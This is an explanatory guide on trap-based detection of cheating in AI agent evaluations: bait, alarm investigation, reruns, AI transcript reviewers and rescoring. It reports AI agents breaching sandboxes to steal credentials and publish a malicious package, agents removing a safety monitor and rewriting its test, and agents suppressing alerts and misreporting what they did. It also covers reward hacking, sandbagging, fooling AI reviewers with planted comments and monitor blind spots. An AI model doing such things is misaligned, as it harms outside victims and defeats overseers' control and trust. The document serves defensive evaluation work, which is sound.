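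Evaluators who replace traps regularly can measure how much less effective the old ones have become by running the same model on old traps and on new ones of similar difficulty. Suppose the model takes the bait in 2% of runs with the old traps and 9% with the new. It has probably learned to recognise the old traps if an earlier model, tested before they could have leaked, took the bait about equally often with both kinds. Without that earlier comparison, the new traps might just be more tempting.

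Changing the bait can make it harder to compare models fairly, because they no longer all face the same traps. Evaluators can run one or two older models on each new set so that a change in the traps isn't mistaken for a change in the models. They should do this while both sets and both models are still available, since the comparison becomes impossible once a developer withdraws the older models.

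However, changing names and locations won't fool a model that has learned to be wary of any password near an obstacle. To check whether a model has learned this, evaluators need some traps of a different kind, such as a misleading results file instead of a credential. They need to keep a few of these unused until a model's behaviour on the familiar traps looks suspiciously good.

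## Investigating an alarm and reporting the result

An alarm shows that something touched the bait or changed a file. The evaluator has to find out why and then decide what to do with the score. Much of the evidence can disappear within minutes if the harness deletes each sandbox when its run ends.

The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. Seeded runs are not control incidents because somebody told the model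 to tamper. Many alarms from harmless bait will also be too minor to count, but the evaluator only learns this by investigating them.

### Stopping the run and saving the evidence

Evaluators should decide before testing which alarms stop a run. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that specifies the response to each foreseeable situation and is enforced by software. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports practices that include shutting down affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. According to The Vanguard USA, shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it.

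When an agent triggers a trap during an evaluation, evaluators should stop the run if the agent may have reached a real system, another run or the monitoring itself, for example by connecting to an unapproved internet address. If the bait, such as a decoy password file, gives no access to anything real and the sandbox is sealed, it is often better to let the run continue, because the agent's next steps are the best evidence of why it touched the bait.

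Stopping should mean freezing the sandbox before shutting it down. Some tampering exists only in memory, such as a replaced comparison function, and ending the program destroys the evidence. The evaluator should then save:

- the full transcript, including any reasoning and any actions that the harness refused
- the sandbox's disk and, if possible, its memory
- file, process and network logs from outside the sandbox
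- the exact versions of the model, harness and task, with their settings
- the list of bait for that run

Refused actions are easy to overlook because they had no effect, but they show what the agent tried to do. According to National Law Review, the agencies list them as evidence to preserve, along with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). An outside evaluator who reaches the model over the internet can't save its weights, so has to ask the developer to keep that version available.

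### What late discovery costs

Anthropic's search of 141,006 past runs shows what can happen when no alarm goes off during a run. Anthropic began the search after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* describes the damage done in the six runs the search found. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took credentials and several hundred rows from a live database. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased prototype scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into an application, but stopped when it concluded the account had nothing to do with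 the test.

PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the run only from the later search. Anthropic suspended all its offensive hacking evaluations on July 23, including those with nothing wrong with them. It told the affected organisations about the run on July 27. Until then, it had not warned them to replace stolen credentials.

Searching old transcripts also takes a lot of time. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 87% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, which is about the best that METR achieved in the tests described below. On 141,006 runs, it would find about five of the six bad runs and raise roughly 7,050 false alarms. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take one person about seven months to check. The runs were supposed to be offline, so evaluators could have set an alarm on any connection to a public address,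 and it would have gone off during the runs.

Other companies have had similar delays. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini.

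### Four explanations for the same contact

Once the evidence is saved, the evaluator can combine the transcript and the outside logs into one timeline. Any action in the logs but not in the transcript needs an explanation. The evaluator should also search other runs for the same behaviour and for this run's bait.

The agent's own explanation is an unverified claim. The TechRadar article recommends relying on logs that the system receiving a request writes without the agent's involvement. A decoy login service produces such logs. According to National Law Review, the agencies also want people to verify the key facts, with a cross-check by models from outside the tested model's family.

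Four explanations cover most contacts with bait:

| Explanation | Evidence in the records | Likely result of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A broad command touched the bait along with many other files, and no later step depended on it | The agent makes the same search when there is no bait |
| Misread permission | The agent cites an instruction that it took to allow the act, and reports the act openly | A clear rule against the act nearly ends it |
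| Shortcut for the score | The act helps only with the score, often after honest attempts have failed | The agent continues despite the rule, or looks for another shortcut when the bait is gone |
| Deliberate concealment | The agent deletes traces, alters a log or denies something it knows it did | It hides the act again when asked about it or when it expects a check |

Concealment can accompany any of the other three explanations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an example from ordinary engineering work at OpenAI. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra had to copy part of a system from reference code, and another agent had told it never to disable the safety monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it loosened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Astra and the subagent both took this as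 permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether Astra had removed the monitor, Astra said no.

The agent might have made the removal after misreading its permissions, but that can't explain why it denied doing so. Before calling a denial deliberate, an investigator should check that the agent still had the relevant facts in its context, since an agent can lose track of earlier steps or of what a subagent did.

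The evidence of concealment is weaker in OpenAI's other case. A researcher told an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent first decided that the instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts, then changed its mind and had them suppressed. It truthfully told the researcher that no messages had been sent, but did not mention the suppressed alerts. OpenAI does not yet know whether such agents fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it.

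### Reruns as a test

To find out, OpenAI plans to compare paired evaluations, restart agents many times from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity, according to Help Net Security. Evaluators can use the first two methods to investigate an alarm from a trap.

One set of reruns keeps the bait and adds a clear rule against the action that set off the alarm. If the agent used a fake credential in 12 of 20 reruns with the old instructions and in none of 20 with the rule, a good explanation is that it had thought the action was allowed, though the rule may also have made it suspect a trap. If it still uses the credential in 10 of 20 reruns with the rule, it is hard to argue that the agent misunderstood its instructions.

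Another set removes the bait and keeps everything else the same. If the agent still makes the same broad search, it was probably not looking for the bait, but if it tries to edit the grader instead, it was probably trying to raise its score.

Restarting from a saved point is useful when the contact is rare. The evaluator restores the sandbox and transcript to just before or just after the contact, then runs the model from there many times. This avoids repeating hundreds of runs to reach the same situation.

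A few reruns are not enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If a model would repeat an act in 30% of reruns, there is about a 17% chance that five reruns will all miss it, and about a 3% chance that ten will. Even a large set of reruns only measures what the model tends to do in that situation. The results can make an explanation of the original run more or less likely, but they can't prove it.

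### Reviewing transcripts with AI

People can read the transcripts behind a few alarms, but they can't read thousands to find tampering that the traps missed. CAISI uses AI reviewers to search transcripts at that scale and has people check what the AI flags.

CAISI deliberately made its first reviewers over-sensitive, because nobody looks again at a run that a reviewer passes. Simple criteria worked well at this stage, such as flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. The reviewers gave the number of each suspicious message so a person could go straight to it. CAISI reused the human verdicts to test later versions of the system.

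CAISI also ran several models as reviewers. While it was still writing the criteria, disagreements between the models showed where a rule was unclear. The finished system still combines their scores, which gives a more graded measure of confidence than one reviewer's verdict and reduces the effect of occasional mistakes.

Reviewers' reliability depended heavily on the information they received. They had trouble working out from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI told them whether it had. They also mistook honest solutions for cheating, especially in hacking puzzles, where the flag may be in a very odd place. They became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution, and did best with concrete examples of what to report and what to leave alone.

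The intended solution should serve as a reference, but runs should not have to match it, because an agent may find an honest solution that the benchmark's makers never thought of. This is one reason to keep people in the process.

AI reviewers can also be manipulated, because they read text that the tested agent wrote. For example, an agent could claim in a code comment that the evaluator had approved an edit to the tests. The agencies recommend treating any monitored output as a possible attack on the monitor, according to National Law Review.

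### How well AI reviewers detect cheating

MALT, METR's collection of labelled transcripts, contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 tasks. METR tested AI monitors on the transcripts that people had reviewed. It chose a false alarm rate of about 5% because its staff could not check more false alarms than that during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

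These figures probably overstate how often the monitors would catch cheating in general. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, which it found through odd scores, keyword searches and AI classifiers. Cheating that all of these methods missed isn't among them, so nobody knows how often the monitors would catch it. The sandbagging examples were often obvious, and most came from models that METR had told to sandbag.

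The monitors also missed some blatant cases. In one, an agent that had to speed up a program replaced the computer's clock function, so the scorer measured a thousandth of the real time. One monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and called the agent's work valid optimisation. A timer outside the sandbox would have caught the false measurement.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much worse results on the TRACE benchmark, which has 517 transcripts of programming work, 249 of them honest, and covers 54 kinds of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and three software engineers checked them. The best reviewer, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

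The paper's name for this score is "Detection Rate", and its text treats the 63% as the share of hacks found. But the score is a macro F1, which works differently. For each class (hacked and honest), F1 combines the share of that class the reviewer found with the share of its verdicts for that class that were right:

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts / (verdicts given for the class + true members of the class)

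Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest transcripts. On the full set of 268 hacked and 249 honest transcripts, a reviewer with no false alarms would score 45% by catching only about one hack in eight, and 63% by catching about 35%. A reviewer that caught every hack but wrongly flagged two-thirds of the honest transcripts would also score about 63%. A coin flip would score about 50%. Readers can therefore infer little from GPT-5.2's score about how many hacks it caught. Everything Claude Opus 4.5 flagged was a real hack, but it missed most of the hacks.

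Every model in TRACE did better with several transcripts side by side, and the models identified the kind of hack more accurately when most of the other transcripts were honest. An evaluator can likewise give the reviewer a suspicious run together with several confirmed honest ones, preferably of the same task, though TRACE did not test whether matching the task helps.

Reviewers recognised altered tests fairly well but were much worse at recognising leaked information or misused tools. They often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about it. Instructions to reviewers should rule out both excuses, since neither makes a score valid.

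Using several models may help less than it seems. The three best reviewers agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as repeated runs of a single model did (90.1%). The different models therefore probably share many of their mistakes, and a hack that one misses will often get past the others.

Results from *Terminal Wrench* and *RH-Detect* showed that newer reviewers have not clearly solved the problem, so an evaluator should test reviewers on transcripts from the evaluation itself.

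### One case from alarm to verdict

In this invented case, an agent has to repair a fault that breaks a program's database connection. The evaluator has planted a fake password for a scoring database in the file `archive/deploy.env`. The rules forbid the agent from using credentials it was not given. At 10:14, the canary alarm reports that something has opened the file.

The run continues, because the false password is only for a decoy service that refuses every login. When the run ends, the harness saves the sandbox. The access log shows that the command `grep -rn "DB_" .` opened 1,312 files in two seconds. It printed 41 matching lines, one of which contained the password, so the model did receive it.

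The agent then opened a file of connection settings that had appeared in the same output, corrected a time limit and ran the tests. It never went back to the archive folder, and the decoy service recorded no login attempts. The evaluator searches the agent's commands, network requests and submitted work for the password, as plain text and in common encodings, and finds it only in the output of the agent's earlier search.

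The agent searches the whole project in 17 of 20 reruns without the bait. In another 20 reruns that start just after the password appeared, it never tries the password.

The verdict is accidental contact, so the score stands and the run is recorded as a false alarm at the "opened" level. If the agent had gone back to open `archive/deploy.env` on its own, an accident would have been a poor explanation. A login attempt would have broken the rule.

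These results do not rule out that the model sometimes uses stolen passwords. Twenty restarts without a login are compatible with a true login rate of up to about 14%. The agent may also have recognised the password as bait and left it alone without writing this down. That would matter to an evaluator measuring the tendency to tamper, but it would not affect the score.

### Voiding, failing or rescoring a run

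If the evaluator concludes that the model tampered, they can void the run, count it as a failure or rescore the work with a trusted grader. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but tampered in 10 of those 60. The trusted grader finds that its work was correct in 4 of the 10.

| Treatment of the 10 runs | Calculation | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 60/100 | 60% |
| Void them | 50/90 | 55.6% |
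| Rescore them | 54/100 | 54% |
| Count them as failures | 50/100 | 50% |

A rival that honestly passes 55% of the tasks would rank below this model if the evaluator voids the runs, but above it if the evaluator rescores them or counts them as failures.

Voiding assumes that the model would have done as well on the missing tasks as on the rest. This is often too generous, because agents have more reason to cheat on tasks they can't solve. A model that solved 50 tasks honestly and cheated on the other 50 would score 100% after the cheating runs were voided. Voiding failed attempts even raises the model's score. If the 10 tampering runs had been among the 40 failures, the average would rise from 60% to 66.7%.

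Counting tampering as failure means the agent gains nothing by it. But the average then mixes skill with conduct, and 50% underestimates what this model can do. Rescoring the work with a trusted grader gives a better estimate when the agent changed only the grader or the results file. It doesn't work when the agent read the answers, because the trusted grader will pass copied work. It is then best to remove the agent's access to the answers and run the task again.

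CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs when cheating is rare, and adding an automatic check that scores them as failures when it is common. The choice hardly matters when tampering is rare. If 600 of 1,000 runs pass and one of those passes involved tampering, discarding that run gives a pass rate of 59.96%, and counting it as a failure gives 59.9%. When tampering is common, evaluators should choose how to treat the affected runs before they see the results, and also publish the average score under each alternative.

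### Repairs before the next run

After a serious incident, the practices call for operators to check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent, The Vanguard USA reports. Operators should also confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions, according to National Law Review. Replaying those actions is also a good way to test a repaired trap.

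The agencies recommend testing monitors with attacks by both people and AI systems, but using AI attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. This condition is sensible because many of the summer's incidents began as security tests.

The Vanguard USA reports that they suggest placing canaries to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds. Even a single reading of a canary outside the sandbox is strong evidence that something went wrong, because an honest agent in a properly sealed sandbox can't reach it. Bait inside the sandbox lacks this advantage, but evaluators who want to protect a score still need it to detect agents that tamper without leaving.

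### What to publish and what to keep private

"We used honeytokens and found no cheating" gives a reader almost nothing to judge. The table shows what a useful report would contain, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Traps | One false credential and one decoy answer key per run |
| Runs | 300, made up of 10 runs of each of 30 scenarios |
| Rules | Instructions forbade outside solutions and credentials the agent was not given |
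| Alarms by level | Seen only: 47 runs; opened: 9; used: 0 |
| Verdicts | All 9 openings came from broad searches |
| Detection rate | 60 of 100 seeded runs (95% interval: 50–69%), all by models told to cheat openly |
| False alarms | 2 of 200 honest runs at "opened", 0 of 200 at "used" |
| Signs of suspicion | The model mentioned a possible test in 96 runs and identified the bait in 4 |
| Transcript review | Two AI reviewers; people checked every flag and 30 unflagged runs |
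| Scores | No runs voided, failed or rescored |

The report needs to give the rules and settings in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the test. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that others had posted. Public transcripts also let outsiders work out how much the version-history loophole had affected the SWE-bench leaderboard.

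But a transcript can reveal a trap. Evaluators should keep private the bait, the secret key behind its tokens, any scenarios still in use, and any traps held in reserve. CAISI suggests publishing data on a representative subset of tasks, so that the others can be used in future tests, and sharing solutions only on request. METR did something similar with MALT, releasing 7,179 runs on tasks that were already public and withholding the other runs, partly to keep the private tasks out of training data.

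Readers then have to trust the evaluator about the private part. An outside auditor can inspect the traps under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full list of traps before testing begins, and release the list once the traps are retired. Anyone can then hash the released list and confirm that nobody changed it after seeing the results. The list should include a long random string, kept secret until the list is released, so that nobody can check guesses about the traps against the published hash.

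If an agent harms people outside the evaluation, evaluators should tell them without waiting until the traps are out of use. The practices call for sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' security teams, according to National Law Review. Evaluators can nearly always do this without revealing the bait, because victims need to know only which systems the agent entered, when, and what it took.
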